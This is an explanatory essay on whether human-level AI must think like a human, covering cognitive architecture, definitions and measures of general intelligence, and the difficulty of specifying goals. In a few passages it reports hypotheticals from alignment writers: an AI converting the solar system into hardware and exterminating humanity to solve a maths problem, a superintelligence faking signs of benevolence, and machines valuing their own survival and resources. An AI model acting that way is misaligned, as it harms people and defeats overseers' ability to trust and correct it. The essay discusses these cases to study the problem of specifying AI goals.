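# Must human-level AI think like a human? Cognitive architecture and the difficulty of specifying goals

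## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A human-level artificial intelligence matches human performance by whatever means, while a humanlike one resembles people in how it works, its strengths and weaknesses, or its goals. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the ends their designers intend, includes a two-part claim about why the terms differ in meaning. The first part is that a machine could match human capability without having a mind organised like ours, and that "human-level" is a poorly defined target anyway. The second is that a humanlike design would make it harder to give the machine goals that its designers can rely on.

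In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match by examining about 200 million positions a second. Strong human players examine far fewer; they recognise familiar patterns and study a few promising moves. Deep Blue was therefore at least human-level at chess, even though it chose its moves in a very different way from a human player.

Chess is one task, but the claim concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, in a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), use the term for a human-built agent that can optimise across a wide range of goals. They borrow their definition of intelligence from the computer scientist Shane Legg: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In Legg's mathematical version, an agent is a function that takes the whole history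 of what the agent has received and done so far and returns the next action. The agent's score is its expected reward, summed over all possible environments. Infinitely many such functions exist, and the score depends only on what they do, so the definition allows for a mind that is very capable and not at all human.

### Three ways of being humanlike

Likeness of mechanism means having a similar cognitive architecture, which is the lasting organisation of a mind: its parts, what each part does and how they together select an action. Likeness of abilities means having a matching ability profile, which is a system's set of scores on many separate abilities rather than one overall score. Likeness of motivation means having human-like drives, such as the wish to survive or to be well regarded by others.

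Yampolskiy and Fox, in their chapter in Eden and colleagues, attribute the tight link between function and goals in the human brain to evolutionary history. In general, they write, "a single architecture may serve various goals", and several architectures may serve the same goals. It is easy to assume otherwise because architecture, function and goals go together in people.

Yampolskiy and Fox expect that a faithful copy of a human brain running on a computer would become better than biological brains at communicating and at improving itself, because of its hardware. Its ability profile would then grow less like ours, even though its mechanism is human. Conversely, they report that some AI projects deliberately build limitations from human psychology into their software, which gives a program something of a human ability pattern without copying a human brain.

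A mind can just as easily have human abilities without human motivations, or the reverse. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox discuss a machine that passes a "Moral Turing Test" by predicting how people answer moral questions. Passing does not show that the machine is inclined to act on those answers. A dog, by contrast, shares hunger, fear and attachment with its owner but has very few of the owner's skills.

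Whether a mind's motivation is independent of its mechanism is more contested. People share one architecture and pursue different goals, but those goals grow out of the same basic drives, so they don't prove that a human architecture could work with goals unlike any human's. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú, replying to another chapter in Eden and colleagues, denied that the two are independent at all. He argued that a creature's body determines what it can feel and that its feelings shape its ethics, so a machine with a different body and mind would surely have its own ethics. His argument depends on the premise that emotion is a basic part of any rational being, which he asks the reader to grant without defending it. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that a machine unlike humans would not develop human motives by itself. Engineers might still be able to give it goals that serve people.

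A machine with humanlike motivation wants for itself the things humans want for themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox argue against building machines that treat their own survival and consumption of resources as ends, because humans do the same, and machines and humans might then compete.

### What it means to give a machine a goal

A goal system consists of the parts of a mind that determine which outcomes it works towards. In theory, the simplest kind is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected number. Nobody has found a goal system this simple in humans.

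Goal specification is getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, including in situations they did not foresee, which is the difficult part. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, considers a sceptic's story about an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI does what it was told, but it converts the entire solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky argues that everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is wrong because they use a great deal of mental machinery for such judgements without noticing. He suggests that if an AI fully understood that machinery, designers might not have to compromise.

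Listing every case in advance would not work, so he made it a design requirement that the AI should not need explicit instructions for every situation. In another of his examples, two political factions on an imaginary planet fight over whether to drive on the left or the right, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI that controls the traffic can work out what to do from that shared goal and the facts about which side is safer. Designers therefore have to give the AI the right goal, but can leave it to work out much of how to achieve it.

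### Three routes to AGI

How much of this work falls to the designers depends on how they build the machine.

De novo AI is AI whose intelligence is newly engineered rather than copied from a brain. It could resemble people in some respects, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Whole brain emulation, at the other end, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain functions. An emulation would start out with one person's architecture, abilities and motives.

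Neuromorphic AI lies between them. It copies much of the brain's functional design without copying any particular person. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for brain-inspired computer chips, which are a separate topic.) Its mechanism is largely human, but its motives are an open question because the design doesn't include any individual's motives.

Yampolskiy and Fox argue that the safety task depends on how the AI is built. With brain-inspired AI, the task is to preserve the human values the system already has and keep moral or technical corruption from changing them. With de novo AI, engineers must first define a goal system that helps humanity, then make sure those goals survive as the machine improves itself.

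Today's language models count as de novo AI, though the fit is a little awkward because developers train them on human writing. Their artificial neural networks do not make them neuromorphic in the sense used here. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues point out in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (2024) that such networks bear only the most abstract resemblance to systems that aim to reproduce how neurons work.

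### Four premises

With the terms in place, the claim breaks down into four premises:

1. "Human-level intelligence" is an ill-defined target.
2. A de novo AGI need not share the human cognitive architecture.
3. Its abilities will differ from ours.
4. A humanlike cognitive architecture makes goals harder to specify.

They are different sorts of statement and call for different sorts of evidence.

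The premise about the target is conceptual. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find the meaning of human-level AI "elusive and contested", with definitions that rest on incompatible values and assumptions. Dietrich and colleagues observe that researchers often just identify human intelligence as whatever most humans have. They add that people who talk of replicating it seldom say how much of the rest of human psychology, including motivation, they mean to replicate too. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy objects to using "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. He argues that humans are not general intelligences, so a machine that matched them would not necessarily be one either.

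The premise about architecture is only that an AGI could have an unhuman design. A single working example would prove it, but until someone builds one, the support for it has to come from theory and from narrower systems. The premise could be true even if most AGIs turn out to be humanlike.

By contrast, the premise about abilities is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The writer J. Storrs Hall argues that because computers already far surpass people in some areas, we should not expect AI ever to have a closely humanlike mix of abilities. Yampolskiy and Fox take up this argument in their chapter in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues. Hall coined the word "allohuman" for a machine as capable as a human, but in different areas. The prediction also covers weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* holds that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail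 at tasks that look obvious, and that such failures do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a brilliant score on an IQ test does not justify much confidence about anything beyond the test.

The premise about goals is that humanlike and unhumanlike machines differ in how hard they are to direct. It does not follow from the other premises, which are that the target is vague, that an AGI can have an unhuman architecture, and that its abilities will be unevenly distributed. Those premises concern what machines can be like, not how hard they are to direct.

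The same starting points can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Minds Like Ours*, a talk on AI risk, the robotics researcher Murray Shanahan also firmly distinguishes human-level AI from humanlike AI. But he considers an AI engineered from first principles the worrying case, because it would reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict and so hard to control. He thinks deliberately making AI humanlike is an alternative worth considering, though it has its own difficulties. *an anthropomorphic ai dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes a similar worry. If a mind shares little of the hidden mechanisms behind human thought, people will struggle to interpret any given element of its thinking. If they can't interpret it, they can't predict the general direction of its effects on the world, and specifying those effects is even harder.

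A reader can therefore accept everything the claim says about capability and reject what it says about goals. The part about goals needs a separate argument that some particular feature of human minds would make an AI's goals hard for designers to specify.

### From a mailing list to a book

The first half of the claim is older. In 1950, Alan Turing worried that a test for thinking modelled on humans would exclude machines that think very differently. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, urged researchers to explore a range of minds instead of drawing one line between minds and everything else.

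One candidate for the troublesome feature comes from a late 1998 exchange on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would carry humanity past its biological limits. One message had pointed out that many AI programs already ran on conflicting goals, with an executive module to resolve the conflicts. Billy Brown replied that humans pick their goals sometimes by logic, sometimes by emotion and sometimes on impulse, and that they obey their moral prohibitions only sometimes. He saw no obvious reason to build an AI like that. He thought it would be better to have any number of mechanisms for suggesting goals and a single system for choosing among them.

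This matters for goal specification because a prohibition is unreliable if the mind obeys it only some of the time. But the economist Robin Hanson replied that there was no obvious reason to avoid the human way either, and that "few things are obvious about high level AI organization and design". Neither man offered evidence that one arrangement would be more reliable than the other, so at this stage the idea was a designer's preference.

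*Creating Friendly AI* turned the preference into a programme. Yudkowsky wrote the book-length text for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to analyse how the psychology of AIs was likely to differ from ours and how far designers could control those differences. He used "Friendly" to mean outward behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them. He said explicitly that the term did not imply any particular inner solution, such as duplicating the human instincts for friendship. He also ruled out any method of control that depends on the AI staying unintelligent or believing falsehoods, because he thought such methods might work for a while but would fail utterly in the long run.

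By 2012 an academic press had published the claim, in a collection edited by Eden and colleagues. Its essays argue for and against the idea of a technological singularity, an upheaval that might follow once machines surpass human intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon contributed a chapter on the evidence for an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves in ever faster cycles. Yampolskiy and Fox cite that chapter for the view that the human level is an unstable equilibrium, because an AI that reached it could add hardware or look for improvements in its own source code, and would soon surpass it. In their own chapter, they argue that human minds fill only a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

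They also conceded that their thesis is clearest for superintelligence, meaning machines far beyond any human. They wrote that limited intelligence may well force some humanlike properties on near-human machines, since any mind short of computing power has to take mental shortcuts, and human shortcuts are a response to that shortage. Their case for unhuman minds is therefore weakest at roughly human level, which is the level the claim is about.

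All these authors had a deliberately designed machine in mind. Brown imagined a program in which someone writes the part that selects goals. Yudkowsky planned a goal architecture feature by feature. Yampolskiy and Fox focused on engineered designs that combine existing AI components, and they counted "transparent internal operation" among the advantages of a computer over a brain. In their safety paper, they expected that a de novo AI could show its source code to others, who could then judge whether to trust it, but they warned that a superintelligence might learn to fake the signs of benevolence.

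The claim about goals depends heavily on that expectation. The comparison is between a tangled, brain-like design and one whose goal system an engineer can find, read and correct. Developers of today's language models instead train a large neural network through an enormous number of small corrections, and nobody writes down whatever goal system results. Such a machine can be very unlike a human and still lack the legible goals that were supposed to make unhuman designs safer.

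## Is "human-level intelligence" a well-defined target?

People and machines each have a profile of abilities, stronger in some areas than in others. To compare two profiles as wholes, someone must first reduce each to a single score. Saying that a machine has reached human level therefore assumes that its abilities, and a person's, add up to an overall level.

### From a profile to a single score

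Measuring overall intelligence with a single score requires a list of abilities, a weight for each and a rule for combining them, and there is no fixed way to choose any of the three. Suppose a system scores 100, 95 and 20 on three abilities, and a typical person scores 50 on each. The person's overall score is 50 under every rule in the table, but the system's depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | System | Person | System is |
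|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 71.7 | 50 | above |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the three scores multiplied together) | 57.5 | 50 | above |
| Mean with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 35.5 | 50 | below |
| Minimum | 20 | 50 | below |

There is a reasonable case for each rule. The ordinary mean fits an employer who can give the system only work it does well, because its weakness then matters little. The minimum makes more sense for a pilot flying alone, since one serious weakness can outweigh every strength. The geometric mean is a compromise. A low score lowers it more than it lowers the ordinary mean, and a zero on any ability makes it zero. Unequal weights suit someone who cares mostly about the third ability.

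The list of abilities matters as much as the rule. If testers split the weak ability into four narrower ones and the system scores 20 on each, the list has six entries and the ordinary mean drops to 45.8. The system now scores below the person, although its abilities have not changed.

A system that beat the person on all three abilities would rank higher under any weights and any rule that rewards higher scores. The choice of weights or rule can change the ranking when each is better at something, as the premise about abilities predicts for people and AI.

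### A standard that moves

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard".

The target shifts because people revise it when machines meet it. Mastery of chess once seemed like a summit of human intellect, but it no longer seemed enough after computers achieved it. More recently, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he thinks he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He now says that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Moving the standard isn't necessarily unfair, since chess computers showed that chess takes less general ability than people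 had thought. But a machine that passes today's test may show that this test, too, takes less general ability than people now think.

In discussing vagueness, Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider a careful attempt to solve the aggregation problem. A researcher could classify every type of cognitive task, weight them all, and choose a formula that gives a low total to any system that is hopeless at something important. The resulting Model X might give a system an intelligence level of 3.56. They argue that there will always be an about equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different figure.

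Critics call human-level intelligence an unprincipled standard because it singles out one species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so machines could be measured against apes instead. Humans learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, have a very small working memory and soon lose skills they don't practise. They also depend on their surroundings, and almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. A test built around tasks that humans favour, in places where humans can function, will make humans look general.

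Some comparisons between machine and human intelligence are still meaningful despite these arguments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is much narrower than a person "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If so, this comparison hardly depends on which plausible metric is used. Their argument rules out a precise, non-arbitrary line at which a machine becomes human-level, but it does not affect cases far from where anyone might plausibly draw one.

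Some researchers propose asking how familiar an intelligence is, instead of placing it on the usual ladder from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same underlying mechanisms. They call an intelligence "strange" when it is unfamiliar in these ways, and expect AI to be the strangest that people have yet met. Familiarity is explicitly relative to a chosen group of humans, so it isn't a neutral scale. It also comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar to us than an octopus's.

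### Are humans general intelligences?

Many writers treat "human-level" as a synonym for "general", on the grounds that humans are the one clear example of general intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020) disagrees in *Human ≠ AGI*, defining a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if another agent can learn even one task that no human can. His candidates include recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting someone's age, gender and smoking status from an image of the back of the eye, both of which narrow AI systems could already do in 2020.

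He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If one of these nerves were cut in infancy and fitted with a device that shuffled the fibres in a random but fixed way, all the information would still arrive, but in a different order. LeCun is certain that the brain would never learn to see as well as it normally does, because its wiring depends on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring points in the image. Nobody has run this experiment, so this is only his prediction. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet on a result from real tests. People are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a trivial rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

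LeCun made the argument on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the exchange that followed. He said humans are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* in February 2026, he said people still feel that their intelligence is general because they can imagine only problems they can understand.

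Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and so can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying it was impressive that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

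LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that they are not confusing the two ideas, because humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans.

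Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of his case. Dietrich and colleagues had already pointed out that a laptop would count as a general intelligence if the only requirement were being able to compute anything, within limits of time and memory. Hassabis's point about invention is harder to dismiss. Evolution did not select humans for the ability to design aircraft, yet people learned to do it, which is evidence of a broad, if limited, ability to learn. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), many researchers similarly reply that humans don't have to be the best at every task to count as generalists, especially compared with a calculator.

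Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "AGI". LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noted that most people would call such a machine AGI.

LeCun's argument also counts less against the term "human-level" than against "general". He speaks of rat-level, cat-level and human-level intelligence, and Yampolskiy opens his paper with LeCun's remark that human-level AI may exist even though AGI does not. Yampolskiy treats human-level AI as a lesser target than AGI, which he equates with superintelligence. If they are right, a project to match humans has a finite list of human tasks to aim at. But the list reflects the needs of one species and provides no way to weigh success at some tasks against failure at others.

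### A measure with no humans in it

One way round these objections is to define intelligence without mentioning humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter attempted this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), with the measure that scores an agent by its expected reward across all possible environments. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π.
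- π is the agent, which uses its history so far to pick its next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
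- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
- Σ means "add up".

Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins. Each time, the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the rounds, or 50 cents a round on average. One that always guesses two heads wins a quarter of them. The first agent does better here, but it might do worse in other environments. (The full measure scales rewards so that they cannot add up to more than 1.)

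Because E contains infinitely many environments, the measure cannot give them all equal weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, which halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A certain polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but it takes much longer to write down. Because the measure favours simple environments, agents that reason this way tend to score well.

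The length of the shortest program is a problem because it depends on the programming language. To define K, Legg and Hutter have to fix the language by picking a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they reasoned that changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant number of bits, so they could choose one and keep to it.

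A constant number of bits can still reverse a ranking. Take two agents and two environments, A and B, and ignore all other environments. The first agent expects a reward of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while the second expects 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. On one reference machine, the shortest program is 2 bits long for A and 5 for B, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. The first agent scores about 0.23 and the second about 0.08. On another machine the program lengths are swapped, so the scores are too. Here a difference of only 3 bits changes each weight by a factor of 8. A difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

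In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that scores can depend drastically on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had designed to choose the action with the highest expected reward, using the same kind of weighting of environments as the measure. When AIXI and the measure share a reference machine, no agent can score higher than AIXI. If the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any policy that a computer can carry out can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

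One of Leike and Hutter's constructions helps explain the second half of this. It takes any such policy, however foolish, such as always pressing the same button, and defines an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. One can choose a reference machine on which this environment is very simple, so that it gets a very large weight. Under that weighting, always pressing the same button is close to the best any agent can do. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

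Such a machine is contrived, and the obvious remedy is to require a natural one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the machine with the fewest internal states. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but someone then has to choose the standard machine.

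The reference machine therefore plays the same role as the weights in the three-ability example, and neither the formula nor the evidence determines it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that nobody can apply directly to real agents, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) says that it gives very high weight to the simplest problems. So even someone who accepted a particular reference machine could not calculate a typical human's score and use it as the human level.

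### The best case for a single scale

The strongest evidence for one scale comes from human test results. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every varied set of mental tests. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, can summarise it with a single number for each person. Psychologists call this number the general factor, or *g*. In its simplest form the model is:

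score on a test = (loading of the test × *g*) + remainder

The loading measures how strongly a test correlates with the general factor, *g*, and the remainder covers everything specific to that test and occasion. In typical sets of tests, *g* accounts for a little under half of the variation between people's scores.

This answers the aggregation problem because the weights come from correlations in the data, so no tester has to decide how much vocabulary should count compared with mental rotation. If the tests are varied enough, *g* also changes little when researchers swap one set for another. It also predicts results on tests people have not yet taken, and there is no particular reason to expect that of an arbitrary total.

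Language models show a similar pattern. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that the scores of 591 models on 12 tests correlated positively and yielded a general factor. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that a single component captured most of the variation between models on standard benchmarks. A single number is therefore highly informative for ranking language models against each other.

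A score that ranks people by general intelligence doesn't necessarily rank a language model against a person. A general factor describes how the members of one population differ from each other. People who solve IQ-style puzzles well are more likely to be good at other mental work, but as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that correlation holds in one species. Finding a general factor among models as well doesn't help, because the two factors may not measure the same thing, and tests may not have the same loadings on both.

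A general factor also cannot detect an ability that everyone in the population lacks. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they don't correlate with anything and have no effect on the factor. A model could therefore be at the top of the scale and still be unable to do something that every human can do. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet observes that human intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform, since it would be pointless to include others. The human factor is therefore general only across tasks that humans can perform.

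A common factor also doesn't show that the systems share one underlying ability. Developers who train a larger model on more text may improve its history, algebra and reading comprehension at once, through separate mechanisms. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether their result indicates general intelligence or achievement. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, make a related objection to benchmarks in general. A system may score low because it lacks an ability or only because its training data left out the material, and it may score high only because the data included it. Since developers don't publish their training data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

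### Attempts to fix the target

Several groups have tried to settle the matter by definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts work by its economic value but leaves open which jobs make up "most", and the answer changes whenever the economy does, including when AI makes some kinds of work cheap. Subasioglu and Subasioglu mention a much more precise criterion, reportedly in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft: AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems generate more than 100 billion dollars in profit. Accountants could check that, but profit doesn't measure ability, because a narrow product could earn the money while a brilliant system lost it.

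*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are, and uses grades instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" the top tenth and a "Virtuoso" the top hundredth, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system earns a grade by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The percentiles improve on the term "human-level" by specifying which humans a system is compared with. But the paper leaves open which tasks belong in the range and what share of them a system must master. A system with very uneven abilities could move up or down several grades depending on those choices.

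Dan Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to a full specification in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on decades of test results. They score ten equally weighted domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed.

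This makes the target's list of abilities, weights and scoring rule explicit, but no less arbitrary. Three of the ten domains concern memory: working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them. Merging these into one would change the total for any system with unusual memory. The ordinary mean also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine domains that could not store any new long-term memories would score 90 per cent, whereas under the geometric mean it would score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead in such a case. Human data support the list of abilities, but they show how abilities group together in people, not in machines.

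Goldfeder and colleagues reject all these definitions. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and testable, and they judge a human-based definition of *general* intelligence inconsistent because human intelligence is not general. That objection no longer applies if Hendrycks and colleagues drop the word "general" and claim only to measure human-level performance in ten domains. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the wording matters when it defines a field's goal. They worry that researchers who aim to match humans will neglect valuable tasks that no human can do.

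Goldfeder and colleagues propose their own target, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system qualifies if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond them. They measure progress by how quickly the system learns. This avoids testing a huge catalogue of existing skills, and it comes closer to what Hassabis admires in people. But the aggregation problem remains, because one system might learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, and another the reverse, so someone still has to decide how much each learning speed counts. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, so it is unclear which tasks beyond human ability count.

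Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that the best language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. According to Subasioglu and Subasioglu, Chen and colleagues base their case on increasingly demanding tiers of performance, and hold that performance should settle the question even though nobody can explain in detail how the models' abilities arose. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that the tiers do not all measure the same property, so passing successive tiers does not establish general intelligence. Chen and colleagues' argument is stronger if it is read as a claim about performance alone.

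Chen, Vinyals and LeCun reach different conclusions about much the same generation of AI systems. Chen concludes that these systems have reached the target, Vinyals that they lack some essentials, and LeCun that the target makes no sense. The three disagree about some facts, such as what language models can learn, but also about what to measure, so better measurements would not settle the whole dispute. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings that researchers have given to generality alone. These include being able to perform many set tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike the training data, and accepting many kinds of input.

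### Using a vague threshold

A term can be vague and still useful. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but we can usually tell whether someone is bald. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly below human level, and an imaginary machine that beats every human expert at every task is clearly above it. A planner who wants to know whether AI might replace most office workers within twenty years doesn't need an exact definition.

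When people do need a sharp line, they can agree on one. Legislators set an age of majority even though a person's judgement doesn't suddenly change on that birthday. A company and a regulator could similarly adopt the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, or a list of their own, and know when a system had passed. The line would be arbitrary, but everyone would be using the same one. The problem arises when people use the same word for different lines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this an illusion of consensus and recommend setting specific goals instead.

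For safety, a specific threshold is often better. Yampolskiy notes that an AI can be dangerous without being general, because it only needs to surpass humans in a few strategic domains. The system that scored 100, 95 and 20 could be a serious threat even with an overall score below the human level, if one of its first two abilities were breaking into computer networks.

The vagueness matters more for forecasting the longer the uneven profile lasts. Suppose the system's weakest ability improves by 10 points a year while the other two stay the same. Its mean score is already above the person's, and its minimum will catch up in three years, so the choice of rule makes little difference to a forecast of human-level AI "in about twenty years". If the weakest ability instead stays at 20 for decades, people using the two rules will disagree for that long about whether human-level AI exists.

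## Why might an AGI built from scratch not work like a human mind?

Legg's definition of intelligence is based only on results, so two minds with different architectures could score the same. Similarly, two people can use different methods to sort a pack of cards into the same order. One might insert each card into its place, while the other splits the pack into small piles, sorts those and merges them.

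The definition of AGI allows for a system that works differently from a human mind, but it doesn't show that another mechanism exists for everything a human mind does, or that anyone could build it. People often cite flight as evidence that such mechanisms exist and can be built.

### Birds and aircraft

Birds flap their wings to produce both lift and thrust. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a flying machine that separated the two jobs, with a fixed wing to hold it up and another device to push it along. Aeroplanes still work that way. They have no feathers or muscles, and they carry more and fly faster than any bird.

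Aeroplanes don't flap, but they do have wings. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings independently, and engineers adopted them too, because pushing air downwards with a broad surface is an efficient way to keep a heavy object up. Balloons and rockets fly without wings, but a balloon mostly goes where the wind goes and a rocket soon runs out of fuel. So engineers could easily do without flapping, but found it hard to do without wings. Nobody yet knows whether an AGI could do without something like human memory, emotion or attention, as aeroplanes do without flapping, or would need them, as aeroplanes need wings.

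Aircraft designers also had the advantage of being able to measure lift and drag, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how to score general intelligence. And it is easier to find another way of doing a job when the job is narrower, and aircraft do only part of what birds do. Airliners can't land on a branch or find their own food, for example.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, points out that Deep Blue's unhuman method of playing chess did not generalise to other tasks. He suspected that specialised programs could not even reach humanlike performance in most single domains. That now looks too pessimistic, since specialised systems later mastered Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. His main point was that no collection of such programs would add up to general intelligence. If he was right, an AGI could not rely on many of the unhuman methods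 that work on single tasks.

### A very large space of minds

Sloman urged researchers to explore the range of possible minds, and others later asked how much of that range humans occupy. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky draws all of humanity as a tiny dot on a large map, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in basic design. He suggests that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

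He supports this with a rough count. Among minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, a claim that all of them do something has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many chances to be true.

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a computer program and concludes that the number of possible minds is infinite. A program is a string of binary digits, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. If we copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the copy's favourite number to N + 1, we get a different mind, and we can repeat this endlessly. The 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived are therefore a vanishingly small share of all possible minds.

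The proof doesn't show how many different architectures could support general intelligence, which is what matters for the claim about AGI. If the list starts with a humanlike mind, every mind on it can be humanlike, because changing a mind's favourite number doesn't change its cognitive architecture. Yampolskiy's other version, which adds an ever longer delay after each step of computation, has the same defect. Yudkowsky's count also has a gap, since some generalisations hold by necessity, however many designs there are. For example, no physically possible mind can work through every game of chess before it moves.

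The chance of a humanlike AGI also depends on how developers choose a design, not just on how many designs are possible. Suppose a million designs would work and only ten of them are humanlike. If developers picked at random, the chance of a humanlike AGI would be 1 in 100,000. But developers know that the brain works, and they can study it. If that made them 100,000 times as likely to pick any given humanlike design as any given alternative, the chance would rise to about one half.

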